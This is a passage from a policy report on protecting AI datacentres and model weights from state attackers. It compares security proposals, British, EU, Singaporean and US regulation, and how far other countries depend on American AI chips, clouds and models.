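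American defence contractors that handle military secrets need clearances for their buildings and staff. If a foreign investor controls the company, the government can insist that American citizens run the classified work. Cleared staff can also receive classified warnings.

The government can demand all this because it is the customer. Gekker and colleagues point out that it could also build security into many earlier technologies from the start, because it was their main developer. AI companies, by contrast, have built their models largely with private money for private customers, and can turn down a government contract if they dislike its terms. Even strict rules haven't prevented all spying. In 2016 the Chinese businessman Su Bin pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal military aircraft data from Boeing and other American contractors.

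Telephone companies are probably the closest match to datacentre operators, because they run privately owned networks that serve millions of customers and change all the time. Governments license them and can ban equipment they distrust. Congress provided almost $5 billion to help smaller American carriers remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Keeping that equipment out from the start would have been much cheaper, which is a good reason to set rules for datacentres before companies build them. American agencies have already begun to ban some foreign-made datacentre equipment, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

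The hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone companies even though these companies need government licences. A licence lets the government require good security, but someone still has to write adequate rules and check that companies follow them.

| Tool | Where governments use it | What stands in the way at AI datacentres |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Nuclear power, telecoms | The United States has no security licence for datacentres |
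| Vetting | Nuclear power, defence | Many key staff are foreign citizens |
| Inspection and mock attacks | Nuclear power | Few inspectors understand AI hardware, and the systems change quickly |
| Shared intelligence | Defence | Few AI staff have clearances |
| Public money | Defence, telecoms | The government can't easily tell what companies would have paid for anyway |

None of these obstacles rules out using the tool at a small number of important sites. Vetting is probably the hardest to overcome, because a company that excluded foreign citizens could lose some of its best researchers.

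### What IAPS proposes

IAPS makes four recommendations to Western governments, each of which addresses a different weakness.

1. **Write a security standard for AI datacentres.** It would begin with today's best practice and later rise to a level that could stop advanced states. Governments could then require it in contracts and export licences, and companies could use it to prove their security to insurers and customers.
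2. **Pay for neglected research.** IAPS wants DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to appoint two programme managers, who would cover AI hardware security and the physical supply chain. Priorities would include reducing chips' emissions and stopping the theft of weights.
3. **Share information about incidents and near misses.** Companies would report to the government, which would send back declassified intelligence.
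4. **Move supply chains out of China.** Governments would first find out which datacentre parts come from China, then use import rules and export licences to encourage other sources.

The standard has made the most visible progress, with draft guidance from NIST. The draft is voluntary, but such guidance can become compulsory in practice. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* points out that the government has written earlier NIST publications into its contracts.

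The proposal to share information about incidents might offer the best value, because it needs no new buildings or chips. Moving supply chains out of China would be much slower, because China makes so much electrical equipment. Spies could also still tamper with equipment made elsewhere, since they can bribe factory workers in any country.

### The case for state-funded SL5

Nevo argues that companies are unlikely to build an SL5 datacentre without government support, and proposes a national programme led from the White House. The programme would first study whether existing sites could be converted. The government would then pay for small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. These sites could handle sensitive government work and, in an emergency, house a model that turned out to be more dangerous than its developer expected.

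Full-scale, government-owned sites would follow. Companies would help to run them, much as they do at the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies would stage realistic attacks every three months, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. Most private testers could not do this because they lack the agencies' tools and legal powers.

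The strongest reason for state involvement is that some SL5 measures need powers that only governments have, such as the power to investigate foreign agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may not be able to vet their staff well enough without classified contracts, information-sharing agreements or new laws.

The schedule is less convincing. In 2025 Nevo proposed a two-to-three-year push. In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues, including Nevo, estimated that SL5 would take at least five years. A programme that began that month would finish in mid-2031 at the earliest, at least a year and a half after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. If AI can do most AI research before the programme finishes, SL5 would come too late for the models that need it most.

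### Is it worth the cost?

Nevo expects SL5 sites to cost tens of billions of dollars, which is a lot of public money to spend on an industry that can raise its own. But $30 billion would be less than 6 per cent of what has already been spent on new AI datacentres, which the American Security Project puts at more than $500 billion. Much of the $30 billion would buy computing that the government or its partners could use.

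The American Security Project asks for far less, at least $2 billion in extra cyber and physical defences by 2030. That figure is shaky because its cited source is a commercial guide to datacentre prices. It would also cover only basic protection, not SL5.

The government doesn't have to pay the full cost of protection. In the example at the start of this section, it needed to cover only the part that exceeded the company's own benefit. It could also require the same protection from every developer, which would cost taxpayers little and stop careless companies from gaining an advantage. Companies would then pay for security that mainly benefits other people, much as factories pay to reduce their pollution.

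### Would it slow AI down?

Security measures take time, and a country that delays its own developers to put them in place could fall behind a rival. To avoid this, Nevo proposes that the government create "optionality", the ability to raise security quickly if necessary. The government would develop the chips, software and buildings needed for this now, and companies could keep working as usual until someone decided to use them.

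This answers much of the objection, because research on a secure chip doesn't delay anyone's training run. But the option protects nothing until it is used, and a state could steal a model before the government recognised how valuable it was. No later security upgrade would get the model back. The option is useful only if officials can tell in advance when a model is about to become dangerous and are willing to act on that judgement over companies' objections.

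### Who would control the research?

A government that owned the datacentre could decide who worked there and what they worked on. It might favour military projects or shut out researchers whose politics it disliked. Gekker and colleagues suggest independent audits, possibly run by a joint board of government and industry, to keep either side from dominating. A board would help with everyday disputes, but the government, as owner, could still end the arrangement.

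Banerjee and Aarne prefer a lighter approach, in which the government would buy AI only from companies with good security and would offer to test their defences. This leaves companies in control of their research, but a company can build one secure site for the government and leave its others as they are. American rules for federal cloud services already work in much this way, though the American Security Project notes that they don't extend to commercial AI datacentres.

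Strict security could also protect today's leading companies from competition. If it cost every developer $200 million, that would be 1 per cent of a $20 billion budget but 20 per cent of a $1 billion one. Governments can reduce this effect by applying the strictest rules only to models whose theft would be a top priority for a leading state, since few small companies have such models. Governments could also rent space in secure sites to newcomers.

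Long contracts are harder to make fair. Gekker and colleagues say that public-private partnerships often last more than 20 years, which suits a building but not a fast-changing industry. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so a 20-year contract signed with the leading AI companies of that year would have excluded it.

### What is impossible, and what has nobody tried?

Whatever they do, governments can't give every engineer their most sensitive intelligence without exposing its sources. They also can't closely guard 5,000 datacentres, or promise that a determined state will never get into one. Owners can do very little about bombs, as the former cybercrime prosecutor Brian Levine told Bloomberg Government. Protection from air attack therefore has to come from armed forces and from spreading computing work across distant sites.

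Most of the other obstacles are legal, financial or organisational. Without any new technology, the United States could name a lead agency for AI datacentres, require companies to report near misses, and offer government background checks to the few hundred people with the most access to a leading model. It is unknown whether these measures would stop a state attacker, and the telecoms industry's experience suggests that having a regulator is not enough.

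SL5 falls somewhere in between. A pilot could test RAND's design for a site that only runs finished models, but SL5 for training is much less certain because some of its technical problems are unsolved.

The US government took a first step in June 2026, when Trump signed a memorandum directing agencies to guard advanced models and their datacentres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* adds that officials must draw up a roadmap for access to high-security AI computing facilities. The memorandum mainly aims to help the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI faster, so the first highly secure sites may serve the government's own work and leave commercial datacentres much as they are.

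## What does the law now require of datacentre operators?

No general law in Britain, the European Union, Singapore or the United States requires a commercial datacentre to withstand an attack by a foreign state. The rules in force or close to taking effect mainly require operators to keep their services running and report serious incidents. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also let ministers give datacentre operators orders on national security grounds, but it was not yet law on 5 December 2026.

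### Britain's bill and its timetable

The British government designated datacentres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, giving them the same status as water, energy and the emergency services. The designation imposed no security duties on operators. In its factsheet on datacentres, updated in March 2026, the government acknowledges that there are "currently no minimum requirements" for their cyber security or resilience.

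The bill would fill that gap by adding datacentres to the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which have covered services such as energy, transport and water since 2018. The government introduced the bill in November 2025. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to debate the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both houses must agree on the text before the bill can become law.

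Even then, the duties on datacentres will start only when ministers bring them into force through secondary legislation, the detailed rules made under the Act. MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the government will first consult on technical thresholds. There is no official start date, but Compliance Hub (2026), a website for compliance staff, expects the duties to take effect around 2028, which is plausible given the remaining steps. A campus that opens in 2027 could therefore operate for about a year with no legal minimum standard of security.

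### Which sites would the bill cover?

The bill would cover datacentres with outside customers if their rated IT load is at least 1 megawatt, and those that serve only their owner if it is at least 10 megawatts. Rated IT load is the power supplied to a site's computing equipment in normal operation. Ministers could change these thresholds.

A datacentre's power capacity is a reasonable guide to how many people an outage would affect, but a poor guide to what a spy could steal. A leading model fits in one rack. A commercial site could run seven racks of over 100 kilowatts each and stay below the 1-megawatt threshold, while an AI developer could run about 70 such racks, with some 5,000 chips, at its own site and stay below the 10-megawatt threshold.

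Baroness Kidron's proposed amendment, in the House of Lords' *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would let the regulator add smaller sites if an incident there would seriously affect the economy or daily life. This could cover a small datacentre that hospitals depend on, but the theft of a model might not meet that test either, because the service would carry on as normal.

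The government's case for regulating datacentres is also mostly about outages. Its factsheet describes how two datacentres serving an NHS trust failed in the July 2022 heatwave, taking down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. It adds that ten operators control two-thirds of Britain's live capacity, so one company's failure could affect many customers.

### Security duties and incident reports

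Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to their networks, prevent incidents and limit the damage from any that occur. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), a minister explained that a similar duty requires digital service providers, such as cloud companies, to deal with threats from any source, including threats to physical security. The minister opposed singling out any one threat.

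This "all-hazards" approach covers state attackers in principle. But unlike RAND's security levels, the bill does not specify which attackers a site should be able to stop. An operator could prepare well for power cuts and criminal gangs but argue that defences against a foreign intelligence service would be disproportionate.

The reporting rules would do more against spies. An operator would have to send a basic notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. Copies would go to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber attacks. The operator would then have to tell the customers likely to have been harmed.

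Operators would have to report significant security breaches even if the service never stopped. For datacentres, the bill also covers incidents that "could have had" a significant impact, which would include many of the near misses that IAPS has called for reports of. If an operator caught an intruder in its cooling controls before any damage was done, it would probably have to report the incident, though secondary legislation will settle what counts as significant.

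These rules might not cover a theft from a tenant. If hackers used an AI developer's own accounts to copy its weights, the building's owner might not notice, and it isn't clear that the developer would have to report the theft. Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service includes AI models.

### Regulators and fines

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, would oversee datacentres from day to day. It could demand information, enter and inspect sites, interview staff and order interim security measures. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was to write the detailed rules with Ofcom's help, but the government broke up the department in July 2026.

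SC Magazine UK reports that cyber security policy moved to the renamed Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), while the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, went to the Cabinet Office. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons warned that the changes could delay the bill. The moves also put the officials who write datacentre rules in a different department from the government's leading experts on AI models.

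The bill as introduced set the maximum fine for serious breaches at £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The percentage rose to 10 for disobeying a minister's national security direction. A company with a worldwide turnover of £100 billion could therefore be fined up to £4 billion for a serious breach and up to £10 billion for disobeying a direction.

Fines this large could change which security measures are worth buying. In the earlier example, protection cost a developer $100 million but saved it only $40 million in expected losses. Avoiding a 6 per cent chance of a $1 billion fine would make up the $60 million difference. But Ofcom could fine the company only for failing to meet the legal standard, which may not require that protection.

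### Orders to operators and bans on suppliers

The national security powers are the clearest response to state attackers. Clause 43 would let a minister order an operator to act if a compromise of its networks put national security at risk. In August 2026 the government tabled 64 amendments to create a further power over equipment and services from risky suppliers. A minister could use this power before anything had gone wrong.

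The minister could direct a datacentre operator not to install a supplier's products, or to remove those already installed, whether the supplier was British or foreign. The minister would have to consider the direction necessary and proportionate, and consult the operator and the supplier unless doing so would harm national security. The minister could also forbid the operator to reveal the direction.

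This could deal with some of the Chinese cooling equipment and optical transceivers described earlier, but only if the government knew where they were. The *Memorandum from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2026) explains that operators would at first refer purchases to the government voluntarily. Ministers could make referral compulsory later, with Parliament's approval. The department thinks the voluntary scheme is sufficient, based on current intelligence. That seems optimistic, because an operator that has found a cheap supplier has little reason to invite an investigation.

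Removing equipment can also take years. In 2022, Britain used a similar power to order telecoms companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

### The amendment on AI incidents

AI itself came into the bill late. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services against emerging threats. He also announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. A week later the government tabled an amendment intended to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow.

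In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticises what appears to be the same clause, writing that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Such powers might close the gap around AI developers that rent space in someone else's datacentre. But the government has presented the amendment as protection against attacks that use AI, which differ from the theft of a model. The secondary legislation will have to settle whether a developer must report such a theft.

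### A 100-megawatt site under the British rules

Suppose an American cloud company owns and runs a 100-megawatt AI datacentre in northern England, and rents much of it to an AI developer. The site's capacity is 100 times the threshold.

Within three months of its designation, the company would have to send Ofcom its address, contact details and the names of its representatives. It would have to manage the risks to the networks that run the site, including the networks that control power and cooling. It would have to notify Ofcom of a serious intrusion within 24 hours of discovering it, and send a fuller report within 72 hours of discovery. As a cloud provider, it would also have a second regulator, the Information Commission, with separate reporting duties.

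The bill itself would not require the company to isolate the weights from the internet, shield the building, put its staff through government-style vetting or defend the site against drones. The company wouldn't need a security licence to open. The registration details don't include which models a site holds, so Ofcom would have to ask for that information to work out which datacentres a foreign state would most want to steal from.

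After an inspection, Ofcom could tell the company to fix a specific weakness, such as a contractor's poorly protected remote access to the chillers. A minister could order the company to replace a supplier's equipment. The draft supplier power also covers actions outside Britain, so an order could apply to software the company manages from the United States. The company would find it hard to ignore such an order while it had a datacentre and customers in Britain.

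Clement-Jones, Kidron and Baroness Harding, acting as individual peers and not for the government, also proposed a "last-resort" power to shut down datacentres in an AI emergency. Operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order and practise using it.

Any service at the site that handled data classified as secret or top secret for the government would be exempt from the duties, because other security rules apply to such services.

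### How the legal minimum compares with RAND's levels

The bill doesn't mention RAND's scale, and Ofcom will judge operators against a detailed code of practice. A single code for everything from a 1-megawatt server hall to a giant AI campus will probably set a standard close to SL2, perhaps with parts of SL3. Typical measures would be multi-factor authentication, prompt software updates, monitoring and tested recovery plans. SL4 and SL5 need protections built into hardware, which few operators of ordinary datacentres could justify.

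If that estimate is right, the law would require less of OpenAI and Anthropic than they reportedly do already, since outside reviews rate them at about SL3. It could still help protect their models by improving security at the least secure sites that hold a copy.

Ministers could use directions to demand more from a few important sites, and they could also offer rewards. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), a voluntary code for developers, includes a section on strengthening Britain's security. Strategic datacentres that pass the covenant's tests get help to connect to the grid sooner, according to Clark and colleagues. A connection can take years, so the offer of an earlier one might persuade a company to build to SL4 even if the threat of a fine would not, but the government would have to add that standard to the tests.

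### Objections to the bill

Several proposals in the Lords would have made the bill less demanding for companies. Baroness Neville-Jones wanted to remove the duty to report datacentre incidents that only "could have had" an impact, which would spare operators from reporting many false alarms. The government responds in its factsheet that near misses give early warning of risks, and that the word "significant" keeps the number of reports proportionate. IAPS also argues for reporting near misses, which supports the government's position.

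Clement-Jones proposed that companies certified to recognised standards, such as the international standard ISO 27001, should be presumed to comply, so that they wouldn't have to prove the same thing twice. This could do harm in the case of AI datacentres, because the usual certificates have gaps, though his amendment would have let a regulator challenge the presumption.

He also wanted a single cyber regulator to replace the bill's 12 sectoral ones, and at least eight weeks of public consultation before most new rules. Companies have good reason to worry about the detail, because so much of it will be set later in secondary legislation. The government replies that secondary legislation lets the rules keep up with new threats, and promises to develop them with the industry.

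DCMS accepts that the supplier power could delay purchases or disrupt services. In response, it plans to set time limits for the government's decisions, and it says ministers won't use the power until those limits are in place.

Exclaimer, which sells email software, points out that customers may mistake a genuine warning for a fraud, especially if it tells them to change their passwords. Its advice to agree on a trusted channel in advance is sensible, though it has a product to sell. A state that had broken into a datacentre could also send false warnings to the datacentre's customers.

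### Singapore and the European Union

| Rule | Status | Datacentres covered | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's bill | Not yet law | From 1 MW, or 10 MW for own use | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover (10% for defying a security direction) |
| Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill | Passed in October 2026 | About two-thirds of the country's 70 | S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore |
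| EU's NIS2 directive | In force through national laws | Medium-sized and large providers | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important firms |

Singapore's law requires major datacentres to hold a licence. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules with the passing* (Lee, 2026) reports that the law covers security, resilience and energy efficiency, and that operators may also face action if they break their economic promises. Licensing gives Singapore's government more influence than Britain's will have, because Singapore can set conditions before a site opens.

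The law grew out of an outage in October 2023, when a cooling fault at a datacentre in Singapore interrupted services at two banks, DBS and Citibank, and about 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals failed. When the government proposed the law the following year, it named fires, water leaks and cooling failures among the risks. Better protection for cooling systems would also make sabotage by a state harder, but the rules do not target espionage.

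The EU's NIS2 directive is further along than Britain's bill. Governments had until October 2024 to turn it into national law, though many were late. The directive sets the same 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines as the bill, plus a final report within a month. The first notice must indicate whether the operator suspects a malicious act, which helps authorities tell attacks from accidents.

In 2024 the European Commission also defined which datacentre incidents are significant. They include a complete outage, service limited for more than an hour, data compromised by a suspected malicious act, and compromised physical access to the site. An operator would therefore have to report an intruder in its server hall even if every machine still worked.

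NIS2 covers state attackers in the same indirect way as Britain's bill. It requires firms to manage all hazards, including risks from their suppliers, but doesn't define the attacker they should be able to stop. Its datacentre rules also leave out sites that a company runs solely for its own purposes, so they might not cover an AI developer's private training site. Britain's bill would cover such a site if it were 10 megawatts or more. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act deals mainly with capacity and dependence on foreign suppliers.

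### The United States

American critical-infrastructure policy rarely gives companies binding duties. The main exception would be the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

Companies have no duties under the Act until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026. The draft would cover most companies above a certain size in the 16 critical sectors, so it would probably cover large datacentre operators as part of the information technology sector. A serious loss of confidentiality would count as an incident even if no service stopped, so the theft of a model should count. Unlike Britain's bill, the draft would not generally require reports of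 failed attacks.

NIST's controls are closer to what would stop an attack by a state, but they are voluntary. In August 2025 NIST proposed "overlays" for AI. Each overlay selects measures from NIST's general catalogue, on which the SL5 draft is based, and adapts them to a particular use. One is for companies that develop AI models, and others are for organisations that use AI assistants or agents.

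An engineer can get far more practical guidance from an overlay than from the phrase "appropriate and proportionate". Britain will soon have a regulator with the power to inspect datacentres, but it has no detailed standard for stopping an attack by a state. Much of the technical detail already exists in the United States, which has no regulator to enforce it. Ofcom could use NIST's work when it assesses the largest AI sites, without waiting for Britain to write its own standard.

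## How much of other countries' AI infrastructure is American?

An order to remove a risky supplier's equipment is practical only if other equipment can replace it. An AI datacentre's most important supplier is usually American, as are that supplier's closest rivals. American companies designed almost all the AI chips in use outside China. They also run about half of the datacentre projects outside the United States, measured by investment. Other countries have more choice of servers and models.

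Published estimates of the American share range from 18 to over 90 per cent because they count different things. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three questions: how much AI computing a country has on its territory, which countries the datacentres' owners come from, and which countries the chip designers come from. A country can have a lot of AI computing on its territory and still depend on foreign datacentre owners and chip designers.

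| Layer | American share | What the figure counts | Nearest alternative from elsewhere | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | About 96% | Computing power of the chips NVIDIA and Huawei will produce in 2026 | Huawei | Probably not before 2030 |
| Chip software | Not measured | | Huawei's CANN | Weeks to many months, once the new chips arrive |
| Servers | Not measured | | Lenovo, Eviden | A year or two |
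| Networking | Not measured | | Huawei, Nokia | As long as the chips inside a rack, about a year elsewhere |
| Cloud service | Over 70% | Three companies' share of the European market | OVHcloud, STACKIT | A year or more for one large customer, over a decade for Europe |
| Model | About 60% | Foreign models that government-backed projects adapt | Mistral, Alibaba | Weeks to months |

Nobody has measured the switching times, so these are rough estimates.

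### Chips

The most quoted figure is that NVIDIA supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. The index is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The figure isn't a market share, because a project with 100 chips counts as much as one with 10,000. It is also probably too low, because the chips used in many projects are undisclosed.

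Computing power is a better measure. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei, China's leading designer, to produce 1.5 million. NVIDIA's chips are much more powerful, so its output would equal 23 million H100s (a 2022 NVIDIA chip commonly used as a yardstick), and Huawei's would equal 880,000. NVIDIA would therefore account for about 96 per cent of the two companies' combined computing power. The comparison leaves out smaller Chinese designers, but also the American designers AMD, Google and Amazon.

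Countries that wanted to switch from NVIDIA to Huawei would struggle to get enough chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records suggest that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, leaving 18 per cent for all other countries. If those countries took the same share of NVIDIA's 2026 output, they would receive the equivalent of about 4.1 million H100s. Huawei's entire production could replace only a fifth of that, even if none went to China. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind NVIDIA's until at least 2030.

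Software makes it hard to switch from NVIDIA's chips, even to another American company's. Programmers use NVIDIA's CUDA software to run calculations on its chips, and a good deal of AI code depends on CUDA. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, warn that moving to AMD or Intel would mean rewriting a lot of code. A company that runs a standard model with common tools such as PyTorch might switch in weeks, while a developer with its own training software could need many months.

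### Servers and networks

Servers are easier to replace. CNAS names HPE, Dell and Supermicro, all American, among the main suppliers to national projects, along with China's Lenovo. The French company Eviden also builds large systems. A government can change supplier the next time it buys machines, but the new servers will probably still contain American chips.

Reliance on American networking equipment varies by part of the network. Companies in several countries, including Nokia in Finland, sell the ordinary equipment that links a datacentre to its customers. The very fast links inside a rack are part of the chipmaker's own system, so a datacentre would normally replace them together with the chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the bandwidth of Huawei's version at less than half that of NVIDIA's. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting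 384 chips in one system, compared with 72 in an NVIDIA rack.

### Who runs the datacentres?

Hawkins and colleagues, who include researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, surveyed nine large cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe. Together they have about 70 per cent of the global market. The providers had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of connected datacentres, and 132 of these had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of those 132 regions, which were spread over 33 countries, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU.

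American companies ran 87 of these AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies only 6, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. At most 26 of the American-run regions can be in the United States, so American companies ran at least 61 of the 106 regions abroad, or about 58 per cent.

The survey counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with 100,000. It also leaves out smaller cloud companies, government supercomputers and AI developers' private sites, so Europe's total is higher than six.

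In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) accounted for differences in datacentre size by using investment as a stand-in for computing power. They searched public reports on 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned datacentre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. Their data end in the third quarter of 2024.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
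|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| From the host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | Almost none |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but these tend to be the expensive ones. Their share of investment is 48 per cent overall and 56 per cent among projects with a stated AI purpose. The 48 per cent figure assumes that none of the unidentified operators is American. Leaving out projects with unidentified operators would raise it to 75 per cent, which is probably too high, because the big American cloud companies are easy to identify. The true share is likely to be somewhere in between. Projects in China are also badly under-reported.

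In its proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act, the European Commission (2026) says that EU providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. Three foreign hyperscalers have over 70 per cent. European providers may still have grown, because the whole market did. These are shares of the market for all cloud services, from email storage to AI, so they can't show who owns Europe's AI chips.

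A single customer can move its data and rewrite its software in a year or so, but a whole continent can't, because the other providers lack the capacity. EU providers would need more than five times their present market share to take over the three hyperscalers' customers. The European Commission aims to double that share to 30 per cent by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

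### Models

Most governments that want a national model start with an open-weight one from abroad and train it further on local data. Of the 25 projects in the CNAS index that name their starting model, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) puts the American share of these foreign starting models at three-fifths. France's Mistral is a common alternative. Chinese models, which were largely absent before 2025, now appear in projects in six countries.

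This layer is the easiest to change, because switching mainly means repeating the extra training on a different open-weight model. But the figure covers only national projects, not the chatbots that a country's companies, schools and ministries use every day, many of which run on closed American models. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 partnerships under the OpenAI for Countries programme by June 2026, and governments that join can't inspect or alter the underlying model.

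About 40 per cent of the model projects in the index now train their own model from scratch. Around two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. A small model can still be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, and the adapted version translates confidential documents better than one of Meta's models.

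Even a model trained from scratch usually needs American hardware. South Korea's A.X K1 has 519 billion weights. Its developers include Rebellions, a Korean company that designs AI chips, but they trained it on up to 1,536 NVIDIA chips.

### What do "sovereign" products change?

American companies now sell products to meet the demand for independence. Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the main "sovereign AI" offerings of NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and a looser selection from smaller companies around the world. They worked mostly from the companies' own announcements and didn't test the products. They describe three kinds of sovereign cloud.

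- **The American company runs it.** Software controls keep the data in the customer's country, and Microsoft lets customers hold their encryption keys outside its cloud.
- **A local company runs it.** S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, operates a cloud built on Google's technology. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has only EU-based staff, but Amazon still owns it.
- **It runs disconnected from the company's global cloud.** The equipment sits in the customer's own building or another secure site, and local staff with security clearances manage it. The buyers are mostly armed forces, intelligence agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

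Each step gives local people more control over daily operations, but the underlying technology remains American. NVIDIA also sells ready-made AI datacentres, called "AI factories", which a national telephone company often operates. The Stanford researchers found them in 25 countries. A country that buys one may no longer need Amazon or Microsoft, but it then relies on NVIDIA for chips, networks and software.

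Smaller companies also depend on American technology. Sovereign Australia AI plans to build an Australian model for Australian users, but it still needs NVIDIA's chips. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that sovereign products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate," dependence.

Their institute receives money from NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers consults for Google. This makes the main finding more credible, because it contradicts the funders' marketing. Their advice that governments accept some dependence on American suppliers suits the funders much better, so it deserves more caution.

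### Two national flagships

The CNAS index lists the suppliers to individual projects, so readers can trace who controls each part. Two of these projects are presented as serving national autonomy. One is sold under the name Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, and the other, Adastra2, is an extension to a French national supercomputer that the French government cites as a contribution to its "strategic autonomy".

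| | Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | Adastra2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public owner | Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement | GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency |
| Building | In Abu Dhabi, on infrastructure from the Emirati company G42 | CINES, a public computing centre in Montpellier |
| Chips | More than 4,000 from NVIDIA | 112 from AMD |
| Servers and network | Not stated | HPE |
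| Daily operation | Oracle | CINES |
| Software updates | Not stated, but probably Oracle | Not stated, but probably CINES, with software from AMD and HPE |
| Models | Not stated | Not stated, but probably the users' choice |

Abu Dhabi's government keeps its data in the emirate, but an American company runs the service. The French centre has a far smaller computer, which also uses American chips and servers, but its own staff run it. This gives France more control, because the centre can decide who uses the computer and when to install an update.

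The table doesn't show who installs updates at either site because CNAS doesn't record it. This matters because whoever installs them can change how the whole system behaves. A government that publishes only a site's location and number of chips leaves out much of what determines its independence.

The index's budget figures are also hard to interpret. It lists $3.54 billion for the Abu Dhabi project, but 4,000 chips would cost about $160 million at Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for a recent NVIDIA chip. The budget probably covers much more than this one system. CNAS also warns that its investment totals mix early announcements with money already spent.

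### The parts that national plans overlook

AI datacentres also depend on materials and services that national plans rarely mention. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, November 2026), a University of Cambridge study, divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to datacentre capacity. For each of 47 countries and territories, Liu and Turobov recorded which elements local companies supply and which ones anyone produces there. They then checked 117 policy documents for mentions of each element.

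Company headquarters and production are often in different places. Swiss companies supply nine of the elements, but only one is produced in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, including chip packaging and testing, while Vietnamese companies supply one. Vietnam's government can inspect the factories on its soil, but their foreign owners can move them.

A third of the 137 elements don't appear in any of the policy documents. Four others, including public subsidies and national datasets, account for about a third of all the references. A government could follow its plan fully and still have a datacentre that depends on an unlisted foreign material.

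The Cambridge map shows that the United States and China are unusual in having several positions in most or all of the 14 layers, while many other countries appear in only one or two. The map can't be used to work out an American share, because a country that supplies 1 per cent of an element counts the same as one that supplies 90 per cent.

### America's own dependence

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes NVIDIA's chips, mostly in Taiwan, and prints the most advanced circuits with machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. Much of the memory that goes beside the processor comes from South Korea. The 96 per cent figure for chips therefore refers to design, and the American share of manufacturing is far smaller.

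A war over Taiwan would stop most new AI chips from reaching datacentres in America and elsewhere, but chips already installed would keep working. A country that rents computing from an American cloud company is in a weaker position than one with its own chips, because it needs that company's service every day.

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. The estimate covers chips of all kinds throughout each country's economy, including those in cars and phones, so it is only a loose guide to the risk for AI datacentres. The United States can also put more pressure on its suppliers than most countries can, because those suppliers rely on American customers and technology.

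### How independent is China?

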